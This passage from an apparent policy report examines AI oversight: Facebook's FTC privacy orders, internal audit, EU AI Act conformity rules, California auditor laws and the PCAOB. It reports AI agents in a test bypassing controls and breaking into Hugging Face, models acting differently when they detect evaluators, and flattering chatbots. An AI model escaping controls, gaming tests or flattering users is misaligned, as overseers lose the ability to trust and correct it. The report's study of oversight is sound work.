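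|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 2.7% |
| Three checks with a shared blind spot | 22.2% |
| The same three, plus a fourth with the same blind spot | 20.6% |
| The same three, plus an independent source that misses half of all problems | 11.1% |

The independent source in the last row is worse than any of the original checks, but it adds far more than another check of the same kind would.

The calculation assumes that one detection is enough to stop a problem. But OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite some expert testers' unease. Adding checks can even make a warning easier to dismiss if managers judge by the overall balance of results.

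### Why layers fail together

Four causes of shared blind spots are common in AI oversight:

- Every layer relies on the same company documents. If a risk assessment omits an experiment, the internal reviewer, auditor and regulator may all fail to ask about it.
- The same company pays for several layers, so the people working in them have similar reasons to avoid an unwelcome finding.
- The layers use the same narrow criteria. Three checks for catastrophic risk could all miss a chatbot that makes its users dependent.
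- Each layer relies on the one before. An auditor accepts the internal review, and the regulator accepts the audit.

One overseer can also wait for another, as when auditors under the EU's Digital Services Act withheld conclusions on duties that the European Commission was investigating.

### Facebook's 2012 consent order

All four causes affected the oversight of Facebook's privacy practices. In 2011 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the company of deceiving users, for instance by letting outside apps collect almost all of their personal data after promising to share only what the apps needed. Facebook settled, and in August 2012 the FTC finalised a consent order that required a comprehensive privacy programme and an independent assessment of it every two years for twenty years. The FTC had no authority to fine Facebook for the original deception, but could seek civil penalties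 if the company broke the order (FTC, 2012).

Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC as its assessor. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group that sued to obtain the assessments, PwC interviewed Facebook's employees and observed its controls. In 2013, 2015 and 2017, PwC concluded that those controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness" to provide reasonable assurance of users' privacy.

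During this time, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan built a quiz app on Facebook's platform. About 270,000 people used it, but the app also collected data about their friends, affecting as many as 87 million users in total. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. PwC's 2015 assessment covered the period when the app was collecting data, and its 2017 assessment covered the period when Facebook discovered the transfer, but neither led the FTC to investigate.

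Both assessments noted that Facebook required developers to agree to its policies, but Kogan had broken those policies. The FTC later alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers or their apps before giving them access to users' data.

Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, explains how such an assessment could miss the problem. Facebook's management wrote the criteria, and PwC looked for evidence that the company met them. In Gray's example, an assessor might confirm that a company has a strong password policy, whereas a more thorough auditor would try to set a weak password and see whether the system accepted it. Gray worked from heavily redacted reports and could not see PwC's contract, so PwC may have done more testing than the public versions show.

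The FTC then relied on PwC. In 2015 the FTC noticed that PwC had left out independently operated companies that Facebook owned, and it raised a similar concern in 2017. According to EPIC, the FTC accepted the replies without further inquiry. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* records that the FTC did not charge Facebook with any violation of the order between 2012 and 2018, despite many complaints. EPIC made some of those complaints, so it is not neutral, but the dates support its criticism. The FTC announced an investigation only in March 2018, after journalists had reported on Cambridge Analytica.

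After its investigation, the FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook often decided whether to enforce its policies against a developer based on whether Facebook benefited financially from the relationship. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra* (2019) cites internal documents showing that apps that spent more than a certain amount on Facebook advertising could go on collecting excessive data, while those that spent less lost access. PwC could have confirmed that the policy existed without discovering this motive. To find it, an assessor would have had to compare Facebook's enforcement decisions with its advertising income.

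### The 2019 settlement

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 33 days of its 2018 revenue, and to accept a new order. The order at least partly addressed each cause of shared failure.

| Shared weakness | Change |
|---|---|
| Same company documents | The assessor must gather, sample and test evidence itself, and may not rely mainly on management's statements |
| Same payer | Facebook still selects the assessor, but the FTC can approve or remove it |
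| Narrow criteria | The order sets more detailed requirements and demands a privacy review before every new or changed product |
| Reliance on the previous layer | The assessor reports every quarter to an independent committee of the board, and the FTC can demand evidence as it would in a lawsuit |

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must also certify the company's compliance, with civil and criminal penalties for false certification. But Chopra, one of two commissioners who voted against the settlement, objected that Facebook could still decide how much data to collect as long as it documented its decisions. JD Supra quotes him comparing this to a regulator that, instead of requiring seat belts, asks carmakers to document their pros and cons. He also thought that Facebook's illegal gains probably exceeded the penalty, and noted that the majority had cited no analysis of those gains. The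 majority replied in Simons, Phillips and Wilson's *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips* (2019) that the settlement went far beyond what the FTC could expect after years of litigation.

The new assessor, Protiviti, reached a very different conclusion from PwC. Its first report, in July 2021, found that the foundations of the privacy programme were in place but that "gaps and weaknesses" required substantial further work. According to the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, some of these gaps concerned outside developers, the area that had led to the earlier case. Facebook's public account, *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021), emphasised the company's progress and cooperation with the assessor.

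Protiviti's findings suggest that the stronger rules made the assessment more useful, but they do not prove it, because Protiviti was also applying more detailed requirements to a programme that was only months old. The findings later led to a dispute over enforcement. In 2023 the FTC used them to propose further restrictions, including a ban on making money from minors' data and a pause on new products until the assessor confirmed that no material gaps remained. Facebook, by then called Meta, challenged the FTC's power to change the order. The Commission decided in January 2024 that it did have this power. That April, almost three years after Protiviti's report, Meta (2024) argued that it had more than met the requirements for its privacy programme.

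### An internal auditor who reports to the board

The 2019 order gave Facebook's assessor direct access to the board. An internal audit department has that access permanently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a department could work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive proposes an audit plan based on the company's main risks, and the board approves it. The auditors then examine records, interview staff and report to the board without going through the managers whose work they have checked.

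Auditors could work at three levels. For a chatbot that flatters its users, a model-level audit would check whether the company's tests detect flattery. A system-level audit would check whether monitoring detects a rise in flattery after release and whether anyone responds. A governance-level audit would establish who approved the release and whether safety staff could have stopped it.

Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on governance audits alone. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it had left known software vulnerabilities unpatched. An auditor who read only the policies could have missed the unpatched software.

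Internal auditors can examine sensitive records without taking them outside the company. But auditors who come from its technical teams may have to judge controls they recently helped to design, so Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for them. Gomez and colleagues also favour keeping a chief audit executive inside the company while bringing in outside specialists for particular audits, though this requires careful rules on who sees what and who owns the findings.

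Release schedules also put pressure on audits. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit cycle would span about three releases. Internal auditors could complete a narrower review in six to eight weeks, but managers might still resent the delay. Frequent requests for interviews and records also take staff away from other work, including safety. Competition gives the company another reason to keep these reviews small.

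Letting auditors report directly to the board helps only if the board is willing to act. Before the 2019 settlement, Zuckerberg was both chief executive and chairman of Facebook's board, and held shares with special voting rights. An auditor who bypassed him as chief executive would have reached a board he chaired. The independent privacy committee was meant to solve this problem. But even independent directors may hesitate to give up revenue, and they approve the audit plan. Gomez and colleagues focus on catastrophic and systemic risks, so a board could follow much of their advice without asking its auditors to examine whether advertising or engagement targets harm users.

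The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to assign responsibility for assurance over systemic risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require them to set up an internal audit department.

### Evidence the company does not control

Evidence from outside the company's compliance process is less likely to miss the problems that process misses, though its sources vary in how independent they are.

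| Source | What it can add | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Messages and decisions that managers did not give to auditors | They risk their careers and may see only part of the story |
| Incident reports | Evidence of what happened after release | If the company writes them, it can leave incidents out |
| Researchers with data access | Tests that the company did not choose | Platforms can restrict or withdraw their access |
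| Journalists | Leaked records, interviews and publicity | They investigate few cases, often after the harm |
| Private lawsuits | Internal documents disclosed under court orders | They are slow and expensive, and may settle before trial |
| State attorneys general | Subpoenas, penalties and court orders | They have limited staff and political priorities of their own |

Researchers have an independent motive but may still need the company's cooperation. Burnat and Davidson note that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta restrict access to data, which prevents outsiders from checking the platforms' claims. Incident reports from victims avoid this difficulty, because a victim can describe an attack that the company responsible would prefer not to disclose.

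The sources often work best together. Rhode Island's suit over Meta's scam ads, for example, draws on Reuters' reporting. Gray proposed in 2018 that the FTC identify and support people who report violations, and that assessors report directly to it. Both changes would give the FTC information the company had not filtered.

Lawsuits can also change a company's behaviour before a judge rules. In August 2025, Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over their son's suicide. The next month, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he was "encouraged" by the company's actions and a conversation with its chief executive (Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). Another plaintiff wants a court to stop ChatGPT from providing therapy and to require safeguards against reinforcing delusions (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s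 Delusion Through ChatGPT*). A court could order such changes, not just recommend them as an auditor could.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A year later, on 16 November 2026, Bonta sued OpenAI on California's behalf. The suit concerns an attack in July, when about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

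Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the figures are right, someone who relied on the public disclosures would have known of at most about a third of the incidents. The difference alone does not prove deception, since OpenAI may not have had to publish every incident and some may have been minor.

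The state also alleges a commercial cause in its complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). It alleges that OpenAI put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" and that this made the attack foreseeable. To prove this, California would need evidence of how OpenAI made its decisions, but it complains that the company answered its subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. An attorney general can be independent of a company and still have trouble getting its records.

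OpenAI has acknowledged that its models bypassed controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems. It said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly and adding monitoring. It also said the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data, but Hugging Face found that the models had accessed five customer datasets.

California wants court orders to end the alleged practices, repayment of improperly obtained money, surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. The total penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. It would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents once for each entity, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled users the same way. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a $400,000 penalty.

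### Whether late evidence is worth the cost

California sued about four months after the attack. In the Cambridge Analytica case, the FTC began investigating about four years after the data collection started, and the settlement came another sixteen months later. Neither the investigation nor the settlement did much to protect the people whose data had already reached Cambridge Analytica.

Outside evidence can still prevent harm if companies expect it. A manager who knows a message may appear in a newspaper or in court has a reason to fix a problem earlier, although some may respond by writing less down. This deterrent is uneven because journalists and lawyers tend to choose cases with large companies and identifiable victims, and may not pursue a small harm spread across millions of users.

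Routine audits cover more than lawsuits do and can happen before a release, so lawsuits would be a poor replacement for them. It would be cheaper to require auditors to use outside evidence. For example, an assessor of Facebook's privacy programme could have traced a sample of users' complaints and researchers' findings through the company's records, and asked why Facebook had acted against some developers and not others.

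## Which safeguards can be carried out today

An auditor tracing users' complaints through a company's records needs a method, trained staff and a right to see the records. Many of the safeguards described so far lack at least one of these. Some are laws that have yet to take effect, and others are small pilots.

| Safeguard | Ideal form | What has been done | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company documentation | Measures each harm and how well each safeguard works | System cards and EU risk reports, with few such measurements | Companies don't want to publish the figures, and laws rarely specify them |
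| Check before sale | An outside body tests the system against precise standards | EU law passed; most providers will assess themselves | Late standards and national authorities |
| Audit of AI developers | A yearly audit of the whole company, with full access | Voluntary assessments; Illinois will require audits from 2028 | Few qualified people and no agreed method |
| Licensing of auditors | Only competent, independent auditors may work | Two California laws, with deadlines in 2028 and 2029 | Nobody has written the criteria yet |
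| Embedded assessors | Several independent teams with lasting access | Arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of them short pilots | Companies can limit or end the access |
| Checks after a change | Every important change leads to new tests | Some release tests; investigations of serious incidents | Companies decide which changes to disclose |
| Tests for dependency | A reliable measure of harm to users | Tests for flattery; surveys of heavy users | No agreed measure |
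| Re-checks of auditors | A second team repeats a random part of each audit | Pollution audits in Gujarat; proposals for AI | No body with the money and legal power |

More money would pay for staff and computing, but it would not supply a measure that nobody has developed or make a company open its records.

### The EU's high-risk rules

The EU AI Act contains one of the most detailed plans for checking AI systems before sale. Its high-risk rules cover AI for uses like hiring, education and credit, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

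For most of the listed purposes, Article 43 of the Act lets providers do this check themselves, which makes it a first-party audit. A company that makes software for ranking job applicants, for example, reviews its own quality procedures and technical file, signs a declaration that the product conforms, and can then sell it. Among the listed purposes, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, may need an outside assessor, and their providers can usually avoid one by following official standards in full. Outside assessors have a larger role for AI in products, where other EU laws may already require them.

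A provider can also conclude that a system serving one of the listed purposes isn't high-risk because it poses no significant risk. The provider must document this conclusion and register the system, and national authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

Self-assessment has some value, because a provider that signs a false declaration risks a fine and the removal of its product from the market. Europe also has far too few assessors to send every hiring tool to an outside body. But under self-assessment, the provider decides whether any remaining bias is acceptable, even when fixing it would delay a sale.

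The Act's requirements are general. For example, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards were supposed to turn such requirements into criteria a provider could test, and a provider that followed the standards could presume that it complied. In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

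The legislators who later postponed the rules cited this delay without explaining it. It probably arose partly because the work began a year before the Act was final, in committees that decide by consensus. The subject is also difficult. A standard for lifts can specify a load in kilograms, but experts can reasonably disagree about how many qualified applicants a hiring tool may wrongly reject, and whether it matters who they are.

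The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Its stated reason for the delay is that standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up, which threatened to make compliance much more expensive.

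The argument for the delay is reasonable, because without standards each provider would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, and 27 countries might have judged those guesses differently. But job applicants will wait 16 months longer for the protection, and companies that prepared on time gained little from doing so. The new dates don't depend on whether the standards are ready, so another delay would require another law.

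A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model afterwards without a conformity assessment, until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2030 with no assessment. Requiring an assessment after a significant design change makes sense when the change adds risk, but it could also discourage a provider from redesigning a tool to make it fairer.

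The arrangements for outside assessors also have a gap. Bodies that already inspect products such as medical devices are allowed to assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the rules for such products apply. These bodies will need a full designation under the AI Act by then, or there may be too few assessors when they are needed.

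For AI built into the largest online platforms, the Commission will start from the risk assessments and audits the platforms already produce under the Digital Services Act, which avoids duplicate work. But it will also inherit the disclaimers in those audits, and will have to use its own powers of investigation to fill the gaps they leave.

### Deciding who is qualified

*Going pro*, a 2025 study from the Ada Lovelace Institute, calls current work on AI assurance fragmented and "largely ad hoc". Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. By this rule, an audit of whether a chatbot makes people dependent would need somebody who has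 run product experiments, and probably a psychologist, as well as machine-learning engineers.

California has begun to define the AI auditing profession through SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. The law requires a state agency to write criteria by 1 January 2028 for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider these organizations' technical staff, methods and independence, and develop procedures for suspending them.

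The law is weaker than its subject suggests. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, and those that do can pay it directly, provided the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each organisation must send the state a yearly report on its methods and funding, but the report need not include what it found at any company. An earlier version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), would have created a commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, but the final law includes neither the commission nor the standards.

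SB 813 may nevertheless give developers a reason to buy audits. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company might therefore choose an audit that would look good in court. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public and overlook the harms that affect people most.

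A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that day, nobody outside the register may sell or conduct an audit of the controls a company needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the main provisions. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor or refer a case to the Attorney General. Auditors may not retaliate against employees who blow the whistle.

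Legislators relaxed one of the rules on auditor independence. A 2025 draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of auditors and recommend a law, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. Illinois instead began by requiring audits. Its mandate starts on 1 January 2028, which is also California's deadline for deciding what qualifies an auditor and a year before California must open its register. The first Illinois audits will probably have to rely on whatever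 standards the auditors and developers choose.

### What audits and regulators cost

Brundage and colleagues estimated that a basic audit of a frontier developer would cost $300,000 to $600,000. Computing alone could cost that much. METR later used about $400,000 worth of AI model access to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. OpenAI provided the access free, but a less cooperative company could have made the investigation unaffordable by charging the normal price. The model METR used also came from the same family as those that took part in the attack.

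Many assessors are small organisations with fragile funding and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess, as Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out. Developers also use outside assessors as extra staff during busy testing periods, according to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association. The same few experts may therefore help a company with its testing and assess it soon afterwards. More than 100 researchers and practitioners signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with AI companies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators.

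Auditing the largest developers might not take many people. Suppose ten frontier developers each release a major model every 110 days, and a team of six reviews each release in seven weeks. Each developer would need about 23 weeks of review a year, so one team could cover two developers, and five teams (30 people) could cover all ten. These figures are illustrative, and deeper audits would take much longer. Training enough auditors for these developers therefore seems manageable, although the developers compete for the same people. Auditing every company that uses AI for hiring would be a far bigger task.

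Regulators need money as well. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford that, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. Public funding would keep the fees from driving out the assessors who depend least on corporate clients. In the EU, the 2026 amendments call for "adequate" staff and funds for the AI Office, which enforces parts of the AI Act, but they don't give a number.

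### Checks that follow a change

A yearly audit works for things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release. Things that change faster need the automated monitoring and event-triggered reviews that Brundage and colleagues propose.

For a consumer chatbot, the triggers could work as follows.

| Change | Check |
|---|---|
| New model or new training signal | Repeat a fixed set of conversations that test for flattery |
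| New hidden instructions | Compare them with the last approved version and rerun automated tests |
| Advertising or memory added | Trace what the system does with personal disclosures |
| Sharp rise in late-night use by teenagers | Examine recent updates and product experiments |
| Death or serious injury | Preserve the logs and start an outside investigation |
| Safety team cut or merged | Interview staff and review who can block a release |

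Several of these checks would take little extra work. A company already keeps a history of changes to its software, so it could automatically notify an auditor of each one. The GPT-4o update added a new training signal, which would have met the first trigger, so a test for flattery could have been ready before the release.

A rule for triggering new reviews should compare each version of the chatbot with the last one an auditor examined. Suppose the rule instead required a review only when an update makes the chatbot flatter users at least two percentage points more often than the previous version did. Six updates that each add 1.5 points would raise the rate by nine points without triggering a review. If each version were compared with the last audited one, the second update would trigger a review because the rate would already be three points higher. The auditor should also see the whole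 list of changes, because otherwise the company could call an important one minor.

Some laws already impose duties when an AI system changes. Illinois requires a transparency report before a large developer releases a new or modified frontier model, though it requires audits on a fixed schedule. The EU exempts older high-risk systems until their design changes significantly. Neither rule would apply if teenagers began using an unchanged product more.

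### The dispute over burden

When California considered AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechCA argued that it was premature. They said audits would be costly and inconsistent because the field lacked accepted methods and qualified staff, and that the burden would stifle innovation and competition. They had a point about readiness, but few people will train as auditors if legislators wait for a full supply of them before creating any demand. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of California's frontier AI law, describes the same dilemma, in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late leaves people exposed.

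The competition argument depends on which companies have to comply. A $1 million audit would cost a company with $10 million in revenue a tenth of that revenue, so requiring audits of every company would favour large ones. The usual solution is a revenue threshold, such as the $500 million in the California and Illinois laws. The EU also reduces duties for smaller companies, and its 2026 amendments extend a simplified quality system from the very smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones.

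Dollar thresholds work better for catastrophic risks, which come mainly from expensive models, than for commercially driven harms. A small company can build an AI companion on another company's model and earn its income from lonely teenagers. It would fall below a $500 million threshold however badly it treated them. A threshold based on the number of users, or the number of child users, would fit such harms better.

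Shared tools could keep the cost down for smaller firms. A regulator could publish a standard set of test conversations and a reporting template, and accept one audit for several laws. SB 813 directs California's agency to allow such reuse of audits where practicable. Developers can train their models to pass public tests, so the regulator would have to keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly.

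The chief executive of at least one large developer supports mandatory checks. In 2024 Anthropic thought it was not yet obvious which standards would work, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding tests modelled on aircraft regulation. His proposal covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. It would not examine a chatbot's advertising or its effect on lonely users, so a developer could accept it in full without putting much consumer revenue at risk.

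### What money cannot solve

Some obstacles are gaps in knowledge. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The average effect was small, but the models tended to be more cautious with people who appeared to work at AI laboratories. An auditor's test may therefore show better behaviour than an ordinary user would get. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had identified the user, but newer models' reasoning does not. "We don't really know how to solve it as a field," Transluce's head, Jacob Steinhardt, told Krywko. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it shows no sign of detecting a test, but Steinhardt objects that this finds problems only after they occur.

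The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that there is also little agreement about which risks matter most or how they arise. Predicting how people will use a system is hard too. Research funding may help with these problems, but nobody can promise answers before a law takes effect. In the meantime, an auditor can state what a test measured and how closely it resembled real use.

Part of the problem with dependency, too, is that experts have no agreed way to measure it, but companies could already answer some of the most useful questions about it. A survey can't easily separate cause from effect, but a company can randomly give half its users a version of its AI that flatters them less and compare what happens to the two groups. Companies routinely run such experiments to see which version people prefer. To learn about harm, they would have to measure well-being as well as use, and let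 an auditor see the results.

Some audits need only simple measurements. In the 1980s, American Airlines supplied other companies with a flight-booking system that listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive. Auditors discovered this by examining the order of the results, which required no new science. The airline had kept the practice because it was profitable. Its president did not deny it to Congress, calling the preference "the competitive raison d'etre for having created the system", and regulation followed.

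Legislators can also prohibit a harm directly when they can describe it clearly. The amendments that postponed the EU's high-risk rules also banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of real people without their consent. General image generators must have reasonable safeguards against such use. Regulators will still argue with companies over what is reasonable, but they won't have to wait for a risk management standard before acting against an app made to produce these images.

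## What makes oversight last

With these amendments, the EU strengthened one safeguard and weakened another. Safeguards are most vulnerable once public attention to the scandal that produced them has faded, because companies pay for audits every year, while the people audits protect seldom know when one has prevented harm.

A law can stay in force and still become less effective over time. Governments can cut the regulator's budget or postpone a deadline, regulators can narrow what they investigate, and a higher level of government can override a local rule. New York City's hiring law had little effect, even though its text didn't change, because hardly anybody enforced it. Voluntary promises are weaker still, since a company can change them without anyone's approval.

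AI auditing is too new to show which safeguards last. Financial auditing has a longer record, including more than two decades of public inspection in the United States.

### What Congress changed after Enron

Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. In 2000, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for the company, so a harsh audit could have cost the firm both. At the time, American audit firms largely reviewed one another's work.

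In 2002, after a second scandal, this one at the telecoms company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Act banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also moved the power to hire and pay the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. But the audited company still pays its auditor, so the Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to check the auditors. The Act passed with almost unanimous support, according to a PCAOB statement on its 2026 budget.

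The PCAOB sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked there for 12 years, explains in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) that the board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each inspection.

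Public companies and broker-dealers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, totaling $306 million for 2026, so the audit firms it inspects can't weaken it by withholding money. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose members the president appoints, must approve the PCAOB's budget and standards, and can replace its board.

### Inspected and uninspected auditors

The PCAOB's effect is hard to isolate within the United States because it has to inspect every firm that audits a listed company. Some foreign governments accidentally created a comparison by barring it from inspecting their domestic auditors. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not, all of whom had foreign clients registered with the SEC.

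Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect issued more going-concern opinions, which warn that a client may soon fail, than auditors it could not inspect. They also reported more material weaknesses, meaning serious flaws in a client's financial controls, and their clients did less to make earnings look better through accounting choices. The two groups had not differed observably before the inspections began. The pattern held in countries with and without their own audit regulator.

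The prospect of inspection seems to have made auditors more willing to tell clients what they don't want to hear, such as that they may fail or that their controls are weak. The Gujarat pollution experiment also stopped plants from choosing and paying their own auditors. Lamoreaux's results suggest that inspection can help even when the client still pays the auditor. This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, though, because governments decided whether the PCAOB could inspect auditors in their countries, and the countries that refused may have differed in other ways.

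Inspections also seem to improve work that the inspectors never see. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than the threat of inspection had already improved them. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news once public oversight began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

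*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits* points out that the PCAOB does not choose which audits to inspect at random, so fixing the flaws it finds may not improve a firm's other audits. Firms may also resist expensive fixes, because clients are more likely to dismiss auditors who charge higher fees or issue more critical opinions. The conflict of interest that inspections are meant to counter can therefore limit how firms respond to them.

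### The attempts to shrink the inspector

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC within a year. The provision was a small part of a budget bill that passed by 215 to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025), so the vote doesn't show how many members cared about auditors. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision would need 60 votes, because the Senate's fast-track procedure for budget bills excludes measures that aren't mainly about the budget. Thomson Reuters (2025) called that requirement almost certainly unworkable, and the Senate dropped the provision.

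The SEC could change the PCAOB a good deal without Congress. It removed four of the board's five members and appointed Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chair (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*). The PCAOB's 2026 budget fell by 9.4%, from $399.7 million to $362.1 million. The fee on companies fell by 18.4% and the chair's pay by 52%, and the PCAOB planned to lose 47 of its 864 staff (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*). SEC chairman Paul Atkins called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" (Atkins, 2026, *Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*).

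The case for cuts has some merit. The PCAOB's budget had grown by about 40% between 2022 and 2025, and an outgoing board member calculated that it had underspent its budget by an average of more than 7% a year since 2018. The chair's salary had been $672,676. The acting chair at the time said that the PCAOB could still do its job properly with the smaller budget.

Enforcement fell much faster than spending. The SEC and the PCAOB together brought 39 actions against auditors in 2025, down from 58 the year before, and sanctions fell by 66% to $17.9 million, according to an analysis reported by Ho (2026). Umesh (2026) explains in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* that the PCAOB's new plan directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. This could put scarce staff where they matter most, but it could also spare careless auditors whose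 clients happened not to collapse.

The inspectors are finding fewer problems as well. Their most serious category covers audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. These made up 26% of the audits they examined at Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. EY's share fell from 28% to 5% in 2025. Kramer calculates that chance is very unlikely to explain the drop, and that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%.

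Either the audits improved sharply or the regulator became more lenient. Kramer suspects leniency, partly because the four reports were dated across nine weeks, while the previous year's all had the same date. Some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings. He cites a law firm's advice that there had "never been a better time" to challenge them, but admits he is speculating about a confidential process. The PCAOB has since published a staff update on the 2025 inspections.

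Other changes have gone in both directions. In June 2026 the PCAOB proposed to drop a requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*), and in September it amended the standard. In August it announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialised enforcement units and proposed a permanent inspection programme for auditors of broker-dealers (PCAOB, 2026, *All Updates and News Releases*). Its 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC has yet to approve, is only about 3% below that of 2026.

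### How AI companies revised their promises

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary framework for severe risks from their models, and each has revised it several times. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set safety requirements for each level of AI capability. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not meet those requirements in time, as quoted by PC Gamer.

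Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment. Semafor reports that an Anthropic executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update so far.

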